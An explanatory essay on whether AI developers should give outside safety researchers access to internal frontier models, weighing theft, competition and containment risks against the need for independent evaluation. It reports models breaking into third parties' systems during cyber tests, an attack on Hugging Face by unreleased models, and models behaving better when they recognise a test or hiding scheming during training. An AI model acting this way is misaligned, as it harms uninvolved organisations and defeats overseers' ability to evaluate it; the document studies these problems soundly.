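# Security and competitive reasons for withholding internal frontier AI models from outside researchers

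## Internal frontier models and the access outside researchers ask for

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, sell access to some and keep others for themselves. An internal frontier model is a developer's most capable model, or a version of it, that staff use inside the company and that is not available to the public. Outside safety researchers ask for access to these models, partly to find out how dangerous they are and partly to use them for safety research. Developers grant some requests and narrow or refuse others, mostly citing security and competition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons, stating that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

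A company mainly fears losing its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. An algorithmic secret is unpublished knowledge of how to build or train a better model, such as an architecture (the layout of the network), a training recipe or a method of preparing data. Stealing weights requires getting files out of the company, but a person can take an algorithmic secret by remembering it. Employees and contractors already have access to much of this information, so the relevant risk in giving an outsider access is the marginal risk, meaning the risk added to what already exists.

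### Why the best model is often an internal one

Before a company releases a model, its staff test it, add safeguards and use it themselves. On 1 August 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, drew attention to ten mathematical results that OpenAI had obtained with "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to early September. OpenAI therefore had a working version at least a month before its customers did, and presumably longer, since the proofs took time to produce and check. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's announcement of those results, also mentions an earlier case that year. An evaluation of an unreleased model had led to a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the company published in May.

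Customers also get a different model from the one staff can use. A developer normally trains its public model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It often also has an internal helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Staff need this version to measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

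*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, lists several other kinds of internal model. Infrastructure models do internal jobs, such as AI research or monitoring other models, and the developer never expects to release them. Researchers deliberately train model organisms to misbehave, for example by cheating on their training objective or hiding what they can do, in order to study the misbehaviour. Other versions get extra training on dangerous material, such as biological data, to show how far someone could extend the model's capabilities in those areas after release. The essay also counts a publicly released model as internal when staff run it with enhanced capabilities, weaker filters or connections to the company's own training systems. One public name can therefore cover several private models, and the essay notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report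 appears to list all the derivatives of Claude Opus 4.6 under that name. Some derivatives may never go through a full evaluation, because nobody plans to release them.

Developers also save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, at various stages of training. The public gets at most a model built on the last one. Researchers want the earlier checkpoints so they can see when an ability or an unwanted behavior first appeared.

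Developers also hold back some finished models. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and on 17 November 2026 released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe other unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Neither company has announced such a policy.

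Mills's sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence for some of what they describe. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. Exame reports that the communities that maintain Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. The proof is good evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in other settings. The public record on behaviour is worse, since unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is roughly why outsiders want to examine such models before a release decision.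 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own safeguards.

### Studying a model and using one

"Access" covers two different requests. Some researchers want to study the model itself. Others want to use it to do research, such as writing experiment code, searching the literature, looking for flaws in an argument or running a long series of tests on another system.

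How much access outside researchers need depends on the question they are studying. An evaluator can find out whether a model will explain how to attack a computer network by asking it many times and in many ways. This requires only sampling access, which is permission to send prompts and receive outputs while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model failed a test because it could not do the task or because it chose not to may need its raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from customers. Testing whether safety training survives further training requires fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the researcher chooses. Studying what happens inside the network while it answers requires the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes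 between prompt and output.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined how researchers had accessed and used models in 66 AI safety papers. The sample began with publications from five AI companies and added papers that cited them. Almost every team sampled from a model. Nearly three quarters of the papers on alignment, the work of making a system behave as intended, involved fine-tuning. Papers on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's inner workings, relied most on inspecting and changing internals. None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied solely on a company's API, the programming interface through which customers send prompts. Those teams had built the model themselves, used one with openly published weights, or in a couple of cases combined several routes. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26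 studied an in-house model, compared with one of the 18 from academics.

The sample is small and dates from April 2023, so the percentages deserve little weight today. But a chat interface still doesn't let researchers run experiments that alter a model's activations, however capable the model is.

Using a model as labour is technically simpler. Researchers mostly need to sample from a capable model at high volume, at a price they can pay and with usage limits that allow thousands of runs. They don't need to see its activations. Refusals can still get in the way, because a filter that blocks requests about cyberattacks may also block someone building defences against them. A version with fewer restrictions would then help. A single project can also use some models as labour while studying another. Bucknall and Trager mention set-ups in which auxiliary models grade another model's answers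 or write prompts for it. Researchers generally need only sampling access to the auxiliary models, even where they need more access to the model under study.

The security concern depends on the kind of access researchers want. When a team wants to use an internal model's capabilities on its own research problems, the developer worries about misuse, or about someone using large quantities of output to copy the model. An interpretability team needs access to the model's internals, so the developer worries instead about what those reveal about how it built the model.

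### The forms of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by how deep it goes into the model, and for each depth they set out the benefit to the evaluator and the risk to the company. In rough order of depth, with documents and interviews last because they concern the company more than the model, the main forms are these:

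| Form of access | What the researcher can do | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts by hand or by program and measure the answers; use the model as research labour | The model's abilities, possibly before release; outputs that a rival could imitate; some chance of misuse |
| Sampling from training checkpoints | Trace when an ability or behaviour appeared during training | Clues to how training progressed; versions with unfinished safeguards |
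| Helpful-only version, or filters switched off | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse; estimate how much the safeguards protect | A model that would assist a malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole the login, with a cyberattack |
| Raw chain of thought | Tell inability from refusal or deliberate underperformance; look for dangerous reasoning | Unedited reasoning, including hazardous detail and methods a rival might learn from |
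| Log-probabilities (how likely the model rates each possible next word or word fragment) | Estimate how often a behaviour occurs without drawing huge numbers of samples | Numbers from which an expert can work out parts of the architecture |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out hidden abilities; test whether safety training holds | A way to remove safeguards; datasets and bypass methods that would help attackers if they leaked |
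| Activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) | Search for internal signs of lying; switch off parts of the network; attack the model from within | Architecture, and material for reconstructing some of the parameters or, in extreme cases, the weights |
| Weights | All of the above on the researcher's own machines, with no developer in between | The whole model, in a copy that the developer cannot call back |
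| Internal documents and staff interviews | Check safety claims against the company's own records; learn what went into training and which tests went badly | Algorithmic secrets, data sources, security arrangements and known weaknesses |

White-box access is permission to inspect or alter a model's internal workings, such as its activations, gradients or weights. Fine-tuning is a borderline case because it changes the weights without necessarily revealing them. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning, along with access to log-probabilities, as intermediate "grey-box" access. They also define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine depth of access with the amount of information disclosed.

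A developer can offer nearly everything in the table except the weights through structured access, which lets researchers use a model through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. These controls can be quite fine-grained. As Bucknall and Trager point out, a researcher could train a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations) without ever seeing the activation values. They could also blank out part of the network and watch what changes without knowing what that part contained. Another option is a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that processes code and data without letting the machine's operator or its user read them.

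Researchers may need information about a model as well as access to it, as in the last row of the table. One paper that Bucknall and Trager discuss explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had fine-tuned it with human feedback, a common training method. After publication, the author heard from several credible sources that the developer had not, so the explanation no longer held. A sentence from the developer about how it trained the model would have prevented the error, which no amount of extra prompting could have done.

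How much a developer discloses can vary widely. In one limited disclosure, OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, provide for much more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that access can include checkpoints, source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with the staff responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms for Apollo that extend to selected unreleased models and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.

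Outside researchers also need enough time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones, so extensive access for a short period may yield less than modest access with ample time.

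### Who the outsiders are

In this debate, an outside researcher is a safety researcher or evaluator who does not work for the developer. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes any access decision as a choice of which parts of a model to give access to, with which permissions, and for which group.

Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, test models and publish assessments. Academics mostly study models to publish their findings, and they have depended heavily on open weights and public APIs. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of a state. Contractors do paid work for the developer and may get access that no independent researcher has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that one contractor had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview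 while the model was available only in a limited release. Commercial testers sell evaluation or analysis. They include Goodfire, whose platform analyses model internals, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* names Faculty as one of Anthropic's evaluators.

These categories are a weaker guide to risk than they might seem. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. This applies as much to a nonprofit such as METR, which works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, as to a consultancy. The working arrangement also matters. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal systems and staff, as a METR team began doing at Anthropic in October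 2026. The developer may have a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from an outsider's report before publication, and this partly determines what the assessor can tell the public.

Supporters of withholding internal frontier models argue that every added form of access gives thieves, rivals and misusers another way in, and that the models are becoming more dangerous to lose. Supporters of opening them to outside safety researchers respond that a company that controls access also controls what anyone can find out about its models and who can use them to make AI safer. A third group wants to grade access by risk, giving each researcher what the project needs, with stricter protections for deeper access.

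## The case for withholding access

Anthropic and OpenAI both support outside testing of their models. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted to the US government in 2023, recommends requiring outside red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) before a developer releases an advanced system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls independent evaluation critical to safety. But both companies resist giving many outsiders deep access to models that would be dangerous if stolen or leaked.

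Proponents of withholding access argue that every additional person with access to an internal frontier model makes its theft a little more likely, and that nobody can undo the theft. The stolen model might have no safeguards, and a rival or a hostile state could learn from it. A developer that refuses a request today, however, can still grant it next year, when its protections are better. Proponents conclude that developers should give outsiders only the access their research requires.

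Anthropic made early versions of most of these arguments in its 2023 comment. It asked for auditors who understood machine learning, were security-conscious and could protect valuable intellectual property, whose theft could threaten national security. It wanted audits to demand only the information needed to verify a system's properties, and to be light enough not to undermine American competitiveness. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, takes much the same position in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It wants assessors to receive the minimum necessary information, and to show that they can handle privileged access before getting it. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to fully replicate company tests that depend on sensitive intellectual property.

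In May 2026, OpenAI took a somewhat more open position. It said that since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research had been able to read its models' reasoning traces where they needed them to check for deception or deliberate underperformance. But it made the detail in published evaluation reports "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", without specifying how serious a concern has to be to limit that detail.

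### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

When a customer misuses a model through the API, the developer can close the account, block similar requests or withdraw the model. These remedies depend on the weights staying on the developer's servers. A thief with a copy of the weights can get around these controls, train the model to stop refusing requests, and share it with others.

The more capable a model is, the more harm its theft could do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that thieves could use the most capable models to speed up cyberattacks or create new pandemics. Its author thinks a sharp jump in biological capabilities is plausible within six to twelve months, and points out that defences against a pathogen take longer to build than defences against software attacks. The timeline is a forecast, but a developer has to make some such forecast when deciding who gets access.

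Hardly anyone disputes that the theft of a model's weights is irreversible. The argument is weaker on how a researcher's access would lead to that theft. A researcher with sampling access never holds the weights. A thief who took over the researcher's account could use the model to do a lot of damage, but the developer could cut off access once it noticed.

### Each added party is another way in

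Defenders of withholding can point to the case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used the model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. The essay does not mention any theft of weights.

Anthropic has also been reducing its own employees' access. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began that April, after staff concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The same security concerns give it a reason to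 be slow to grant access to outside researchers.

The developers' defences are also weaker than their critics might assume. RAND, an American research organisation, grades AI security on a five-level scale, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at about level 3. Such a company can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the better-resourced operations of states. One can reasonably conclude that it shouldn't give itself more people to monitor.

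The same essay gives reasons to doubt that outside researchers would add much to the danger. It lists a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and two mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026 that exposed the source code of its Claude Code application and information about Mythos Preview. None of these incidents involved an outside researcher. The essay proposes stronger default security for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model, but it does not recommend shutting researchers out, and it criticizes the fact that these internal models get almost no outside scrutiny.

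### Internal models may lack safeguards

Outside cyber evaluators, like a developer's own staff, need models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic provides such models to them. The versions most useful for safety evaluation would also be the most useful to someone posing as an evaluator. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum wants stronger security guarantees from assessors who receive models with fewer protections than the release version. The Forum is also cautious about sharing documents, because a detailed account of how a safeguard works could help someone defeat it.

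OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, is quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap* as requiring additional safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" capability level, whether or not OpenAI ever deploys them outside the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that this requirement is too narrow, partly because a model can be riskier than others at the "High" level, just below, without conclusively reaching "Critical".

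This is a good reason to be careful with helpful-only models, but a weaker reason to refuse a researcher who wants an internal model to write experiment code, since the developer could supply a version with its safeguards on.

### A leak helps rivals and shortens a lead

In its 2023 comment, Anthropic warned that audits, especially by third parties, could expose trade secrets and so speed up a race between developers or with adversarial states. The effect on safety depends on how a company uses its lead. A developer that is comfortably ahead can slow down to fix problems, but it may not feel able to if a rival is close behind.

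Developers did spend time this way in 2026. In April Anthropic froze, for roughly a month, all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models by rewarding success. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and reinstated those only after fixing them. In August OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company whose methods had just reached a competitor would presumably have found these delays harder to accept.

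But the argument only works if the leading company is more careful than whoever would catch up, and if it uses its lead for safety. Every developer can claim both. A lead can also be a reason to hurry. When President Trump rejected limits on AI development in September 2026, he said he was more concerned about the United States losing its lead over China, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports. Secrecy protects revenue as well as safety, so an outsider can learn little about a company's motive from a refusal on these grounds.

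### Containment during outside testing

The older worries are all about something valuable leaving the developer. In 2026 a new worry appeared, that a model being tested at an outside organisation might attack the computers of people uninvolved in the test.

On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were working in, or interacting with, test environments belonging to Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, the earliest from April. One of the three models involved was an internal research model. All three ran without the classifiers used on Anthropic's public models, and the company believes these would have blocked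 the behaviour.

The tests should have had no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular they did have one, and neither company knew. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Three other developers had the same problem at the same firm:

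- **OpenAI:** On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular.
- **Meta:** The company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for an incident in which its model exploited a weakness in a third party's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).
- **Google:** On 18 September the company confirmed a newspaper report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* recounts.

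Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular's spokesperson called the first three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular later said the same of Google's case. It had told the affected developers in late July, but Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that they disclosed separately, with Google last. Google said it did not need to announce the matter because Gemini had stopped by itself each time and the safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that Irregular had since changed its processes.

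The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for a cyber test that began on 25 July, so that they could work as a real attacker would. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during AISI's testing. AISI spotted the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

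These cases strengthen the argument for withholding because Irregular, which specialises in security, and AISI, a government body with expert staff, were running the tests. If they can lose control of a model, a university group with a small budget might do worse.

### The restrictions that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, internal ones included, when its review first turned up signs of trouble. The internal pause was brief. By 31 August the company had also resumed outside testing, but on new conditions for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards:

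- The test environment has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model itself. The tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
- Every prompt specifies which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

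Anthropic says it follows these practices itself. They are sensible, but they take staff and equipment, so they probably favour established evaluators over newcomers.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised a review of third-party testing rather than new rules. The review was to cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, how it judges requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and reporting incidents. AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

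In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations at testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

### Whether keeping the work inside would have helped

The obvious reply is that the best-known containment failure of 2026 happened in-house. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's test environment, and the news site ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular had no part in it. In its notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) refers to actions the models took within the company's own network. In August, a significant number of its internal workloads on cyber research and on Astra were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Anthropic searched its internal evaluations and also found misconfigurations that models had used,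 although none led to a compromise of systems outside the test environment.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests.

Defenders of withholding can still argue that a developer can watch its own machines more closely than a contractor's. Breaches at Irregular in April and May went unnoticed until July, and one firm's mistake affected four developers at once. Anthropic concluded that its security drive had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". This is a fair argument for controlling where and how outsiders run tests, but not for barring them from testing.

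In each incident, a developer or a government institute had set an autonomous agent to attack computer systems with its cyber safeguards lowered. An academic who studies a model's activations, or sends it text prompts without connecting it to any tools, gives it no comparable means of reaching a third party's server. Irregular was also a commercial partner testing models for the developers, so its record is only indirect evidence about independent researchers.

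Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, which is an argument for having more people examine models. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, in guidance of 16 October 2026, three US federal agencies advised developers both to limit what models under test can reach and to have independent outside evaluators assess their controls.

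### Which premises evidence can settle

Most of the developers' case consists of factual claims. Security engineers can determine whether a particular form of access offers any route to the weights, which matters more than general estimates of theft risk. Incident records can show whether outside researchers have caused leaks, and how often compared with employees and contractors. A developer can state whether the version a researcher wants has its safeguards on. The value of a leaked secret to a rival is harder to measure, though the time competitors take to match an unpublished method gives some indication. Companies' conduct partly shows how they use a lead, but nobody can observe what they would have done if a rival had been closer behind.

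The public figures aren't enough to test the containment claim. All six runs, out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500), involved Irregular's environment, which looks bad for outside testing. But Anthropic's disclosure doesn't give the total number of runs in that environment, so readers can't calculate separate rates for outside and in-house work.

Even with complete figures, someone would still have to judge how much risk of theft or accident is worth accepting for a given amount of safety research. It doesn't follow from the developers' premises that the developer should make that judgement.

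## The case for giving outside safety researchers access

If a developer refuses access and later changes its mind, researchers have still lost the time in between. Supporters of access think such delays will become very harmful, because AI models are doing a growing share of research and researchers without the best model fall behind. Researchers who can only send a model prompts and read its answers may also be unable to detect some dangerous behaviour.

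### The model access gap

In July 2026 Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, published *Model access for third-parties*. Nardo uses "model access gap" to mean the difference in access between a frontier developer's employees and outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups. The post is mainly about using models as research labour.

Nardo expects outside groups to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labour, largely from philanthropists. How much they can do with that money depends on the best model they can rent. If only a company's own staff have a model that makes them ten times as fast, outsiders would need roughly ten times as many people to keep up. Nardo suggests that closing the gap might do more good than a tenfold increase in the outside workforce.

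The gap could open in several ways. A developer might never release its best model, which Nardo considers the most serious possibility, or might release it late. Safeguards on the public version might block useful work. High prices or usage limits might stop outsiders from running a model as heavily as employees do, and outsiders might be unable to fine-tune it for their own tasks.

When Nardo wrote, the most powerful internal models were not for sale to the public. Nardo thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that developers would never widely release a later generation. That hasn't happened, since OpenAI released new Astra models that autumn, though stronger ones reportedly remain internal.

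### What a delay could cost

Nardo illustrates the cost of late release with figures from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. The figures show how many times faster research on AI software would go with a model's help than without it:

| Date | Best internal model | Model three months behind | Model six months behind |
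|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 (uncertain) | 1.5 (uncertain) |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In February 2029, then, a company researcher does in one month what would take seven years without AI. In that month, an outsider whose model is three months behind does nine months' worth of work, and one whose model is six months behind does a little over three. The company researcher is about 9 times as fast as the first outsider and 25 times as fast as the second. In June 2028, with the same delays, the company researcher is only 1.4 times as fast as the first and 1.9 times as fast as the second.

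A delay of fixed length puts outside researchers further behind as AI progress accelerates. If U(T) is the speed-up from the best model at time T, and δ is the delay, an employee's advantage over an outside researcher is U(T) / U(T − δ). This ratio would stay constant if U grew by the same percentage every month, but in Nardo's table the growth rate itself rises. The speed-up is 3.3 in August 2028, 9 in November, 84 in February 2029 and 1,700 in May. With a three-month delay, the employee's advantage is therefore about 2.7 times in November, 9 times in February and 20 times in May.

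A shorter delay, such as the month or more that customers waited for Astra, would do much less damage. Between November 2028 and February 2029, the modelled speed-up roughly doubles each month, so an outsider one month behind would work at about half an employee's speed, or somewhat less. But Nardo expects public models to lag by three to six months, because governments are becoming more involved in release decisions and more capable models need more vetting.

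### How much weight the figures can bear

All these numbers are projections from a model, and nobody has measured a speed-up of 84. Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap for outsiders, who will mostly work in areas where AI helps less than it does in software research. Policy work and conceptual research are likely examples, because answers in those areas are hard to check.

The dates also keep changing. The 2025 version of the AI Futures Model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A later update from the AI Futures Project accounted for the training needed to turn a software improvement into a better model, which makes very fast progress less likely. Nardo's table puts superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) eleven months after automated coding. The update's forecasts also assume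 that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the pauses of 2026 are a reason to doubt that they will.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date for near-complete automation of AI research. It doesn't predict how fast progress would be after that, so it isn't evidence for or against a ninefold gap.

The table illustrates a scenario in which AI-driven research accelerates sharply. If it doesn't, a delay still slows outside researchers, but by an amount closer to the June 2028 figures.

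### Tests that models can recognise

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for a different kind of access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The paper starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave accordingly. A deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. An evaluator who sees only its answers can't distinguish it from a safe model.

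An evaluator who can read a model's raw chain of thought can see when the model writes that it suspects a test. If the model suspects a test without writing so, the evaluator has to look for signs in its activations, which is why Apollo wants white-box access as well as the chain of thought.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in an experiment. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't run this experiment because the API doesn't let them edit the model's reasoning.

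Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much researchers miss if they read only a model's chain of thought. The model expressed awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, but probes of its activations found unexpressed awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

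Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

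Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer, though. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar real tasks from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test, even though they mentioned being tested far more often there.

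The model's success depended on how it identified the test's purpose. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real tasks only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

Hsu and Arnesen's result weakens the claim that outside tests make a model look better than it is, but supports the broader point that answers alone can mislead. They needed the models' reasoning and records of real use to work out what had happened, and an outsider with ordinary sampling access doesn't have either.

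### What Apollo asks for

At a minimum, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to suppress evaluation awareness if the developer can do so in its own tests. More generally, it wants them to have as much access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

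Apollo has an interest in outside access, since it would be one of the evaluators. But some of its best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had no such interest in finding fault with its own tests.

Outsiders may also need to see a model before its training is finished. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay by a researcher at Apollo, considers a model that learns to scheme, covertly pursuing goals its developer doesn't want. The model might reason openly about scheming partway through training, while it is still learning how, but no longer write this reasoning down by the end. Tests of the finished model would then miss it. The author is very uncertain, but thinks it more likely than not that scheming would be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect afterwards.

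Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face as an example. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Developers can provide at least some of this access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Apollo Research later announced a four-month pilot for six of its staff inside OpenAI, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

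It's less clear how much assurance deeper access can give today. In July 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined claims by Anthropic and METR that depend on their assessments being reliable. It argued that neither current capability tests nor auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw deliberately planted in a model, strongly support those claims. White-box access gives evaluators more ways to find a problem, but finding nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe.

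### A company as the only judge of its own models

There would be a case for involving outsiders even if a developer could run all these tests perfectly, because the same company profits from the model, decides whether to deploy it and produces the evidence that it is safe. Few people would accept that arrangement in other industries for a product that could do serious harm.

An Apollo researcher argues in an essay that AI developers have little commercial reason to spend weeks looking for scheming that no customer would notice. According to the essay, developers study their training runs mainly to fix capability and usability problems, and the researcher's impression is that their alignment teams are rushed and short of resources.

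The other argument for outside access is about credibility, and it would hold even if the developer did excellent work. Evidence that a model never schemed in training depends on private records, so the public has no good way to check it. An independent assessor could read those records and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets. Confidentiality is therefore partly an argument for outside access, because it keeps the public from inspecting the evidence directly.

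Anthropic accepts much of the case for outside access. It says it wants to narrow the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of outside evaluators, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But Reuters reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

The principle doesn't require a developer to admit every qualified researcher. One competent and independent assessor with enough access might satisfy it. The principle also doesn't entitle anyone to have the model do work for them. In the discussion under the July post, Nardo pointed out that METR's access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might have let METR study the model but not use it to speed up METR's own research.

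### Safety staff inside developers already have access

Developers employ their own safety researchers, who can use the internal models without creating a new way to access them from outside the company. They also know far more about how their company trains its models than an outsider could easily learn, as the Apollo researcher concedes.

The best argument comes from a commenter on Nardo's post, who argues that only one company will be ahead when safety work matters most, so most good safety researchers will be outside it, including those at rival companies. The leading company may also restrict its best model to a small group of employees. Its own safety staff could then lose access, and they would benefit if the company had already worked out how to share models securely.

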